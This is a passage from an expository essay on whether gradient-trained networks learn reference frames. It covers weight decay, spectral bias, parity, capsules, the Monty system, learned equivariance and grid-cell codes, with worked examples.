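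In the eye example, weight decay neither favours nor rules out a head-centred unit. The code (r, e) needs squared weights of 2 going in and 2 coming out, a total of 4. The code (r + e, e) needs 3 and 3, a total of 6, so it is not optimal under weight decay. But rotating the first code by 45 degrees gives (r + e)/√2 and (r − e)/√2, whose squared weights also total 4, and the first of these units is proportional to the angle relative to the head.

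*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) showed that penalising each hidden unit by a different amount also removes the rotations. At the optimum, each unit then encodes one principal component, in order of variance, and every local minimum is global. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but is slow to rotate the axes into place, because the loss is nearly flat in those directions. The training loss therefore gives little sign that the axes are still misaligned. The usual measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For components whose variances fall in steps of 1, Bao and colleagues' formula gives a condition number of at least 583 for ten components (variances from 10 down to 1) and at least 6,173 for twenty (from 20 down to 1). They sped up training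 greatly by adding a term to each step that rotates the axes directly, but the resulting rule is no longer gradient descent on any loss.

Principal components also need not be the factors a person would name. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied two constraints that can favour separate factors: activity cannot be negative, and high activity uses energy. Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each range evenly from −1 to 1. A unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can go as low as −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4 added to avoid going negative. A unit that encodes e₁ alone needs a constant of only 1. Energy is the average squared activity, which equals the variance plus the square of the constant. Both units have a variance of 1/3, so the mixed unit uses 1/3 + 1.96 = 2.29 and the e₁ unit uses 1/3 + 1 = 1.33.

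By the same arithmetic, the reference frame that the constraints favour depends on which angles vary independently in the training data. If the retinal and eye angles do, the constraints favour separate units for those two. If objects instead stay still relative to the head while the eye moves, the head-centred and eye angles vary independently, and the constraints favour separate units for them.

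Whittington and colleagues also considered networks that receive only mixtures of the factors and have to reconstruct them. Their published theorem covered any nonnegative code, but Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and the corrected theorem applies only to codes that are linear in the factors. The correction includes a counterexample in which a network can represent one quantity with two units, one active when it is positive and the other when it is negative, instead of adding a constant. Four such units that encode mixtures of two factors use an energy of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code. Splitting the pure factors in the same way also uses 2/3, so mixed and separate codes tie again.

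Because ReLU units can form split codes, the evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments. In one-layer linear networks trained on mixtures of six factors, Whittington and colleagues found that units specialised in single factors only when all the constraints were applied, including a penalty on weights. Deeper ReLU networks trained on distorted inputs mixed the factors in early layers and separated them in later ones.

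In another of their simulations, a model was trained to predict its location in a room, whether it would meet an object, and what to do next. When the objects moved between contexts, separate groups of units formed for two reference frames: position in the room and position relative to an object. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the room units became distorted around them. Without the nonnegativity constraint, which also affects the shape of grid-cell lattices, only one mixed group formed. However, the designers had supplied the location in the room as a target and built path integration into the loss.

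### Small weights and wide margins

Gradient descent can also break ties between solutions without any penalty. In linear models, as the earlier example with two weights showed, it selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that with ReLU units this rule still holds exactly for training inputs that are all at right angles to one another, but a counterexample with only three training examples shows that it fails in general.

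A related bias appears in classifiers. Their usual loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never stop growing, but their direction can settle. For an example at (1, 1) that belongs on the positive side, weights pointing along (1, 0) and along (1, 1) both classify it correctly. The margin, which is the example's distance from the boundary, is 1 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes the main results. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on linear models moves towards the direction with the widest margin. Lyu and Li then showed that in a large class of deep networks, any direction the weights settle on meets the conditions that a widest-margin direction must meet, though its margin may not be the widest. *Position* (2026) reports that Lyu and Li also saw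 margins keep growing on image data after the training error had reached zero.

Whether gradient descent reaches the widest margin can depend on the details of training. In experiments with a normalised form of gradient descent, *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) found that training reached the widest margin when every step used all the data, but could miss it with small random batches and no momentum. Correcting for the noise of the small batches allowed training to reach the widest margin again.

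A preference for small weights can favour a reference frame over a table of poses, but it does not determine the axes of a linear hidden layer, because rotating those axes leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

### Why fine detail comes last

Gradient descent may take a very long time to reach even a solution that is clearly the best. In very wide networks trained with small steps, the error splits into components that shrink separately, each in proportion to exp(−rate × time). Each component's rate is the learning rate multiplied by an eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to explain why networks struggle with fine detail.

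A component of the error falls to 1 percent of its initial size when exp(−rate × time) = 0.01, which takes ln(100)/rate, or about 4.605/rate. That is about 4.6 time units at a rate of 1 and about 4,605 at a rate of 0.001. When the fast component has reached 1 percent, the slow one is still at 99.5 percent. If the fast component made up 99 percent of the squared error at the start, the loss has by then dropped by about 99 percent, and training looks almost finished.

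In standard networks, the rates fall quickly as frequency rises. Frequency here means how rapidly the right answer changes as the input changes, so a smooth gradient across a picture has a low frequency and the edge of a printed letter contains high ones. Researchers call the resulting preference for low frequencies spectral bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that this bias appears across many architectures, that its strength depends on the activation function, and that it partly explains why networks generalise well on natural data, most of which is smooth.

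This means a network should learn some reference-frame codes sooner than others. As a cup makes one full turn, each coordinate of its handle traces a single smooth wave, which should be among the first things a network learns. A code in which each unit responds only to its own small patch of floor changes much more abruptly with position, so it should take longer to learn.

### Coordinates supplied as sines and cosines

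Tancik and colleagues trained networks to store a picture. The input was a pixel's two coordinates and the output its colour. Each network saw a quarter of the pixels, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Networks given the raw coordinates produced blurry images. The researchers then replaced each coordinate pair v with a list of Fourier features,

cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), cos(2πb₂·v), sin(2πb₂·v), …,

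with 256 frequencies b drawn at random from a bell curve. Nearby pixels now had clearly different inputs, and the same kind of network learned the fine detail. The scores below are in decibels, where an extra 10 means a tenth of the squared error.

| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One sine and cosine per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 |
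| 256 random frequencies | 25.57 | 30.47 |

The gain from the first row to the last corresponds to reducing squared error to about a quarter on natural images and a sixteenth on text.

The spread of the frequencies mattered far more than the shape of the distribution they came from. If the spread was too narrow, the images stayed blurry, and if it was too wide, the networks overfitted. Tancik and colleagues therefore tuned the spread on separate images for each task. They also tried training the frequencies by gradient descent along with the weights, but the frequencies barely moved from their starting values and the results did not improve. The network could in principle have learned a useful code for position, and better frequencies would have lowered the loss, but training did not find them. Networks that learn modular addition do form Fourier features themselves, but they receive numbers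 as arbitrary symbols, not as raw coordinates.

More recent remedies still supply the frequencies. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the network random Fourier features at several scales, and training adjusts how much weight each one gets. This is easier for gradient descent than finding the frequencies itself.

Muon, an optimiser that many researchers now use in place of plain gradient descent, evens out each update to a weight matrix so that its weak directions move as far as its strong ones. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that this made networks learn the major and minor patterns in their data at more similar speeds. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) discusses simplified cases in which Muon completely removes the tendency to learn simple patterns first, but notes that this doesn't help on every task.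 According to *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026), high frequencies still lag by orders of magnitude with all optimisers that use only the slope of the loss, including Muon. The method in that paper also uses the curvature, which reduces the lag but takes more computation per step.

### Why parity gives gradient descent nothing to follow

Slow components still shrink, but with parity, as described earlier, the gradient contains almost no information about the target. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, chose a random subset of d binary inputs and trained networks to compute its parity. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to express any such parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable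 amount of training.

At any setting of the weights, the gradient measures how the target correlates with certain functions that the network determines. The 2^d parities are uncorrelated with one another, so no function can correlate strongly with more than a few of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient across all possible targets is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For d = 30, the divisor is about a billion. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever parity is the target, for every architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a similar bound for waves along an unknown direction in the input space, which holds when the frequency and the number of inputs are both fairly large. Images have only two input coordinates, so this bound does not explain why Tancik and colleagues' frequencies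 did not move.

The task is hard because the subset is unknown. A suitable architecture can learn to compute the parity of all its inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) adds that the 2017 theorem does not strictly rule out learning parities by gradient descent on individual examples, because a cleverly designed algorithm could reconstruct the parity from exact gradients. The formal impossibility results assume that each gradient contains a tiny error.

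### Functions that can be learned in steps

A hard term can become learnable if the target also contains easier ones. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identified functions whose complicated terms build on simpler ones, and Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two examples. Writing each input as −1 or 1 turns a parity into a product, so the functions are

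h₁ = z₁z₂z₃ and h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Both depend on the same three inputs, hidden among d in total. The second looks more complicated but is much easier to learn.

When a hidden unit's weights all start near zero, gradient descent changes the weight from input i in proportion to the average of the target times zᵢ times the slope of the unit's activation function. At first that slope is about the same for every example, so the change depends on the average of the target times zᵢ. For h₂ this average is 1 for z₁ and 0 for every other input, so only the first weight grows. The unit's activity and slope then begin to depend on z₁. The change in the second weight now includes the average of h₂ times z₁z₂, which is also 1, so that weight grows too. Once the slope depends on both inputs, the third weight grows in the same way. For h₁ the average of the target times zᵢ is zero for every input,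 so none of the weights starts to grow.

Abbe and colleagues generalized this to the condition that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. They proved that a two-layer network in a standard theoretical setting can learn a fixed function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function meets this condition. Nearly all functions that meet it can be learned this way, and the exceptions have special symmetries. Methods that use fixed features and train only the output weights need on the order of d³ examples for both h₁ and h₂, so the advantage depends on training the hidden layer.

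In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended the idea to functions with bigger steps. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjectured that, with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for leaps of 1 or 2, and as d to the power of the leap for larger ones. Ignoring constants, a function with 1,000 inputs would take about a million operations for a leap of 2, a billion for 3 and 10¹⁵ for 5. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks, in which training moves from one saddle point to the next and picks up new inputs each time.

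*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that even the sum of two ReLU units has a leap of 2. A network trained to imitate it first finds the direction halfway between the two units and only later learns to tell them apart. The rule for a cup's handle, X + x cos θ − y sin θ, has a similar structure. The cup's position X stands alone, while each of the other terms multiplies two quantities that appear nowhere else, so the leap is also 2. The theorems assume other kinds of input, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the cup is one of the easier problems.

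### When the training data supply the steps

If the target has no easy terms, designers can add some. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k images at a time, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the k slopes. When they trained on the final answer alone, learning slowed as k grew, until the network made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also trained to output the slope of each line learned the task within 2,500 steps.

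Recent work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, gives this a firmer basis. The training data include a chain of running parities. For example, if the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each parity adds one input to the one before, so the network can learn in small steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) found that with such chains, the number of examples and the training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly gives a much better guarantee of generalisation for parity when the network writes out the intermediate steps.

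A network trained with intermediate answers can learn to do without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows this for parities over a fixed share of the inputs. With noisy gradients and only the final answers, no method that uses a reasonable number of examples and steps can beat guessing by a useful amount. But a transformer trained in stages with intermediate answers learns to give the final answer almost perfectly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, which first learns to write out the running parities and then to produce the answer in a single step. Someone who examined only the finished network would see no sign of the intermediate targets, even though gradient descent could not have learned the calculation from the final answers alone.

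## Designing reference frames into the machine (from 2011)

Designers who doubt that gradient descent will find a reference frame can build one into the network. Geoffrey Hinton, whose family-tree network had learned its own encoding in 1986, did this for vision. Jeff Hawkins also built in reference frames, but he gave up gradient descent as well.

### Why Hinton thought convolutional networks were doomed

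A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors at every position in an image. Between layers of detectors it usually subsamples, for example by keeping only the strongest response in each small block. If a nose detector fires in an 8-by-8-pixel block, the next layer receives the same number wherever the nose is in that block. After several such layers, the network's output is good evidence that a nose and a mouth are present but indicates only roughly how far apart they are.

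In *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* (2013), Hinton told his students that these networks were "doomed" for two reasons. Subsampling throws away the precise spatial relations needed to recognise whose face is in an image. The networks also cannot extend what they know about shape to radically new viewpoints, so they need training examples from every side.

Subsampling is meant to make the network's activity invariant, so that it stays the same when the object moves a little. Hinton called this "a silly goal". The final label should be invariant, but he wanted the activity inside the network to be equivariant, so that moving the object changes the activity in a matching way. The weights would then hold the object's shape, which stays constant. Computer graphics programs already work like this. They store a matrix for each part's place in the whole and multiply it by the whole's pose to draw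 the object from any side.

Hinton also cited evidence that people use coordinate frames. He asked his audience to imagine a wire cube standing on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the other corners. Most people find this very hard, although they know cubes well. (Three of the corners are a third of the way up and the other three are two thirds of the way up.) Hinton argued that the task is hard because it forces people to use different axes from the ones they normally use for a cube.

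Hinton's second example was a tilted letter R. People see at once that it is an R, but to decide whether it is a mirror image, they first turn it upright in their minds. Whether a shape is mirrored depends on the sign of a determinant, which for a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, so no single entry determines the sign. Hinton compared the task to parity, which the previous section showed to be hard for gradient descent, and suggested that mental rotation avoids the calculation.

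Both examples are good evidence that people represent shapes in reference frames, but they provide little evidence about where the frames come from, since people have to learn which way up an R goes.

### How a capsule predicts a whole from its parts

Hinton's alternative was the capsule, a group of units that detects one kind of thing and outputs its pose and the probability that it is present. *Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011), which introduced capsules in this form, describes how a layer of capsules for parts can recognise a whole. Each part's pose is multiplied by a learned part-whole matrix to predict the whole's pose. If the predictions from several parts agree, the whole is probably there.

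The cup from the first section shows the arithmetic. It stands at (3, 2), turned by 90 degrees, which puts its handle at (3, 3). A pose matrix holds the rotation in its upper left corner and the position in its last column. Seen from the handle, the centre of the cup is always at (−1, 0), so the handle predicts

```
0 −1  3       1  0 −1       0 −1  3
1  0  3   ×   0  1  0   =   1  0  2
0  0  1       0  0  1       0  0  1
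```

The last column of the result gives the cup's position as (3, 2). The chip in the rim is at (2, 2), and the cup's centre is offset from it by (0, −1) in the cup's axes. The chip's matrix also predicts a cup at (3, 2). If the chip were at (4, 2) with the same orientation, its matrix would predict a cup at (5, 2), and the disagreement would be evidence against the two parts belonging to the same cup.

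When the camera moves, the same matrix multiplies the pose of every part on the left. Both predictions change in the same way and still agree, while the part-whole matrices stay the same. A network that has learned these matrices from one viewpoint could therefore use them from any other, if it can extract the poses of the parts from the image.

### What the first capsules were told

The 2011 network addressed the problem of extracting poses from pixels. Each of its 30 capsules took an image of a handwritten digit and computed two coordinates, x and y, and the probability p that the capsule's feature was present. The network then had to produce the same digit shifted by up to two pixels in each direction. It received the shift, Δx and Δy, as an extra input and added it to every capsule's x and y. Each capsule used the new coordinates to compute its contribution to the output, which was weighted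 by p.

Backpropagation trained all the weights. The drawing units received only x + Δx and y + Δy, so they could put the feature in the right place only if x and y behaved like coordinates. After training, the capsules' x outputs moved by the right amount when the image moved. Larger versions replaced the addition with multiplication by a known matrix. One version with 900 capsules learned to predict stereo images of cars from new viewpoints, including for car models not in the training set.

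Gradient descent determined which feature each capsule detected and where the origin of its coordinates lay. The designers supplied the number of coordinates, the rule for changing them and the true change for every pair of images. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that a network could in principle work out this change from the two images, but thought it was "silly not to use it" when the change was already known. They argued that the brain gets similar information from its own eye movements. Without the true change as an input, their network would become a much weaker method that finds only features that change slowly.

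### Fewer errors on toys, trouble with photographs

A later design did not use this information. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) gave each capsule a 4 by 4 matrix for its pose. The network multiplied each part's pose by a part-whole matrix to predict the pose of the whole, and a built-in clustering procedure grouped parts whose predictions agreed. The part-whole matrices were trained by backpropagation, with only the object's class as the target. The loss did not require the capsules' matrices to represent poses, but the multiplication made it useful for them to do so.

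They tested the network on smallNORB, a set of stereo photographs of green toys in five classes, taken from many directions. The network got 1.4 percent of the test images wrong, compared with 2.56 percent for the best earlier result. Their own convolutional network, which had over 13 times as many parameters, got 5.2 percent wrong.

A harder test used viewing directions that were missing from the training set. For a fair comparison, Hinton and colleagues stopped training the capsules when their error on familiar directions matched the convolutional network's 3.7 percent. On new horizontal directions, the capsules got 13.5 percent wrong and the convolutional network got 20 percent wrong. The built-in structure helped, but the capsules' error still more than tripled. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a new direction shows sides of a toy that the old ones hide.

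On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles against natural backgrounds, a capsule network misclassified 11.9 percent of images, when the best convolutional networks already misclassified fewer than 4 percent. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) built rotation, scaling and shifting into an unsupervised capsule network that reconstructs images from small templates. Using labels only to name the groups it had found, the network classified 98.5 percent of handwritten digits correctly but only 25 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.6 percent for the best competing method.

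Smith (2020), in *Are capsules a good idea?*, found that capsules may not use the reference frame they contain. He trained a related model on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 97 to 65 percent with rotations of up to 180 degrees, though an ordinary autoencoder's fell from 94 to 34 percent. Adding rotated digits to the training set should have fixed this, but accuracy still dropped sharply as the range of rotations grew. The same happened with the stacked capsule autoencoder. When Smith coloured in the parts, he saw that his model built a rotated digit out of different parts instead of rotating the parts of the upright one.

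Smith's model could express the right solution, and in principle its loss favoured that solution. He attributes the failure to the order of training. The templates have to reconstruct images before the higher capsules can learn anything, and there are many ways to draw a digit from templates. If the templates end up drawing digits inconsistently, the higher capsules have no regular arrangement to discover. Symmetrical parts make this harder, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and so has no single correct pose. Smith still concluded that networks are unlikely to find this kind of equivariance without "significant constraints on network design". His results suggest that the constraints have to cover how the network computes poses from pixels, as well as the multiplication that follows.

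Capsules never displaced convolutional networks, or the transformers that came after them.

### Hawkins's argument from prediction

Hawkins came to reference frames by thinking about touch. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) asks the reader to imagine reaching into a black box with one finger and touching a coffee cup. It usually takes a few touches to identify the cup. After that, the brain can predict what the finger will feel after each movement. To do this, it must know where on the cup the finger will land. That location has to be relative to the cup, because the prediction should be the same whichever way the cup is turned. Hawkins and his coauthors deduced from this that the cortex contains a signal for location on the object. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an episode of The Jim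 Rutt Show, Hawkins extends the argument to every patch of skin and retina, and says that he knows of no deep learning method that stores knowledge in reference frames.

Storing each feature's location in a reference frame takes fewer entries than memorising the movement from each feature to every other, such as "from the handle, 5 centimetres up, comes the rim". For a cup with 20 features, a frame needs 20 locations, while memorising the movements takes 20 × 19 = 380 entries. Memorising movements also fails where different places feel the same. The rim feels the same all the way round, so the current touch alone does not determine whether a given movement leads to the handle.

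This is a strong argument that good prediction needs something like a reference frame, but it doesn't show that designers have to supply one. If a network can't predict touch well without tracking location, then training it to predict touch pushes it to learn to track location. The argument is therefore also a reason for optimism that networks can learn frames on their own, at least where the network can represent a frame and training can reach it.

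The 2017 model took the location as a ready-made input. Its authors said they could not yet give a complete mechanism for producing it, but they suggested the brain's grid cells as a possible source. Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, then built a model in which modules of units like grid cells update the location by path integration. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells in the Neocortex*, proposed that every column of the cortex contains cells like grid cells.

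### What Monty knows before it learns

Monty, the first system built on this theory, stores each object as a set of points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, with the features it sensed at each point. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* explains that the developers left out grid cells to keep the system easy to understand and change. Monty learns by writing features into memory at the current location. It does not use gradient descent and has no trainable weights in the usual sense.

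Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe the system in enough detail to separate its sources of knowledge:

| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A coordinate system for each object | Designers |
| Rules for rotating and adding movements | Designers |
| Surface direction and curvature, computed from a depth camera | Designers |
| Scoring of matches, and strategies for moving the sensor | Designers |
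| The object's name and true orientation during training | Labels |
| Which features lie where on each object | Experience |

To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, an orientation and a location on the object. When the sensor moves, Monty converts the movement into the object's coordinates for each hypothesis and adds it to the location. For example, suppose the sensor is over the centre of the cup and moves by (0, 1) in the room. If the cup is turned by 90 degrees, the sensor has moved by (1, 0) in the cup's coordinates and should now be over the handle. Monty raises a hypothesis's score if what it senses matches the prediction, and lowers the score if the match is poor. It estimates the initial orientations by comparing the surface direction it senses with the ones it has stored, so it can recognise an object in a new orientation.

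Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, after showing it each one in 14 orientations.

| Test | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The rotation errors cover only the objects that Monty identified correctly. For symmetrical objects, the error is the difference between the true orientation and the closest of the orientations that Monty could not tell apart.

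The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, which learn from whole images by gradient descent. They fixed Monty's viewpoint for this test so it couldn't view the objects from behind. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50 percent correctly in new orientations, while a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30 percent. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million photographs identified objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging their orientation. Including that earlier training, it needed roughly 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as Monty. When the researchers introduced the objects one after another, the transformer overwrote what it had learned about the earlier ones, while Monty forgot little.

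These differences are large, but they measure how much a frame helps a learner that has very little data. The transformers had to work out the geometry of rotation from 14 × 77 = 1,078 images, while Monty's programmers had already built it in. To keep the data the same for both systems, Leadholm and colleagues also trained the transformers without augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. The study showed Monty only one isolated object at a time, and did not test it on objects composed of other objects or on learning without labels. In January 2026, the team was still discussing how best to show the benefits of such composition (Thousand Brains Project, *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, 2026).

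So far, extending Monty has meant designing more structure into it. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* extends it to moving objects by building in the laws of rigid-body motion. Monty then tracks each object as it flies through the air and infers how its mass is distributed. After a few throws, it can tell apart boxes that have identical surfaces but different hidden weights.

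### The case for leaving frames to training

The best-known argument against this approach is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped for a while, but search and learning on faster computers eventually worked better. Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, and these cover most of what capsules and Monty contain.

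Sutton's history concerns the long run, so a built-in frame could still be the better choice at any given moment, when data or computing power are limited. He also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so his examples retain some built-in geometry.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, doubts more specifically that AI needs to copy how grid cells work. Monty is evidence for his view, since it gets its results with plain coordinates. Its results don't show whether a learner needs built-in coordinates of some kind.

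Another suggestion is that ordinary networks already have reference frames in their embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent words, images or places. An embedding does give each thing a location in a space. But to serve as a reference frame for a cup, it also has to change in a regular way when the cup moves, and the same rule has to work for the handle and the chip. Embeddings aren't guaranteed to do this, so each network has to be tested.

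### Built-in and learned equivariance

Equivariance allows a more direct comparison because researchers can build it into one network and leave it out of another. A network f is equivariant to a rotation T if f(Tx) = T′f(x) for every input x, where T′ is the matching change in the output. A network without built-in equivariance can still learn it from data, especially data augmented with randomly rotated or shifted copies.

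In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), Gruver and colleagues measured how far hundreds of trained vision models depart from this rule under very small transformations. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Some transformers, which have no built-in equivariance to shifts, were more equivariant than convolutional networks, which are designed to have it, partly because common layers in convolutional networks sample the image too coarsely and break the symmetry. Training can therefore produce equivariance that the architecture lacks. But these models are classifiers, whose labels should stay the same when the image shifts, so much of what the measure captures is invariance, which Hinton thought was the wrong goal for a network's inner layers.

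In protein structure prediction, designers removed explicit reference frames from a successful system. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2021 program, gave each amino acid in a protein its own frame and used a module whose predictions rotated with the molecule. Abramson and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced that module with one that works directly on the coordinates of atoms, without frames or equivariant layers. They had found that simplifying the old module reduced accuracy only slightly, and frames designed for amino acids were awkward for other kinds of molecule. The new system was more accurate on many tasks. Its designers still supplied the symmetry by randomly rotating and shifting the structures during training. The Thousand Brains Project itself says that deep learning excels at protein structure and Monty would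 do badly, because the data are a fixed set with nothing to explore.

A network that learns a symmetry may need more data or computation than one with the symmetry built in. Brehmer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by training equivariant and ordinary transformers of many sizes on a simulated problem in which rigid objects collide. With limited data, the equivariant transformers did better, but data augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary ones trained for long enough. With limited computing power, the equivariant transformers did better at every budget tested.

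Whether that extra computation matters in the long run depends on how it grows. Suppose one network's loss falls as C^(−0.25) and another's as C^(−0.2), where C is the amount of computation. To match the first network at C = 10⁴, the second needs 10⁵, ten times as much. At C = 10⁸ it needs 10¹⁰, a hundred times as much. If the exponents were equal, the ratio would stay constant and would matter less as computers got faster.

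In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. They found unequal scaling exponents, with equivariant networks improving faster with scale, and therefore advised against leaving symmetry for the model to discover. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on raw atomic coordinates for a similar task. With the same training computation, its errors were competitive with those of a leading equivariant network. The transformer had also learned to give less attention to more distant atoms, a pattern built into many molecular networks. The two studies used different networks, and both results can hold because two curves with different slopes can still meet at a particular amount of training computation.

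## Grid cells in networks trained to track position (from 2018)

Grid cells may be the brain's source of location signals, though Monty works without them. In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to track position had developed units resembling grid cells, which nobody had designed. DeepMind, the company behind one of the studies, wrote that the units had "spontaneously emerged within the network".

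### How a repeating code can specify one position

A place cell is a neuron that is active when an animal is at one or a few particular locations. Neuroscientists found place cells in the hippocampus in the 1970s, and in 2005 they described grid cells in a nearby region, the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell is active at many locations, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Most papers call this lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours.

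Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the theory of these cells in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. A rat has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.

A single grid cell gives little information about position, but several modules together can specify it precisely. Suppose a corridor has 990 positions, numbered from 0 to 989, and is encoded by three modules of 9, 10 and 11 units, with the units in each module also numbered from 0. In each module, the active unit is the one whose number equals the remainder when the position is divided by the module's size. At position 437, the remainders are 5, 7 and 8, so the units with those numbers are active in the three modules. No two module sizes share a factor greater than 1,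 so each combination of active units recurs only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps. The 30 units can therefore distinguish 990 positions, which would take 990 units if each position had its own.

Using so few units makes the code more fragile and harder to read. If the module of 9 slips by one unit, from 5 to 6, the new combination stands for position 987, at the far end of the corridor. A weighted sum alone cannot read the code. Adding the activities of the three units for position 437 gives 3 at that position but 2 at 27 others, so the readout needs a threshold or some other nonlinearity.

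### Why shifted copies make path integration easy

When the animal takes a step forward, the network has to update its code. If unit 7 in the module of 10 is active, unit 8 must become active next, whether the animal is at position 7, 437 or 987. Ten connections, each from one unit to the next, handle that step everywhere in the corridor, and all three modules together need 30. Longer steps work the same way. A step of five positions from 437 changes the remainders from (5, 7, 8) to (1, 2, 2), the code for 442.

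A code with one unit per position is just as simple to update, but it needs 990 connections. A code whose units are active at scattered positions is much harder to update. Suppose one unit is active at positions 12 and 40, a second at 13 and a third at 41. When the first unit is active, a step forward could activate either of the others. So the network has to take the whole combination of active units into account, and what it learns about one position doesn't carry over to the rest. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that scattered codes are the most efficient way to distinguish positions, and that grid cells are the most efficient code that also allows path integration.

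Subtracting remainders also shows how far to travel from one position to another. Position 100 has remainders (1, 0, 1) and position 437 has remainders (5, 7, 8). The differences, (4, 7, 7), are the code for 337, the distance from 100 to 437. The same subtraction works from any starting point.

The networks described below learned from targets that gave locations in the room, so their designers supplied the reference frame. The experiments test whether gradient descent finds a grid code for those locations.

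### Square grids from speed and direction

In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another so that activity carries over between time steps. It had 100 units, each with activity between −1 and 1. At each of 500 time steps, the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction of movement and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. The direction was relative to the room, so the network didn't have to work out which way the animal was facing. But neither the inputs nor the target outputs contained anything like a repeating lattice.

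The loss included penalties on squared activity, which Cueva and Wei call a metabolic cost, and on the input and output weights. They also added noise to the units and set the speed to zero for much of the time, for example 90 percent, so the network had to hold its position in memory despite the noise. They trained the network with Hessian-free optimisation, a relative of plain gradient descent that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

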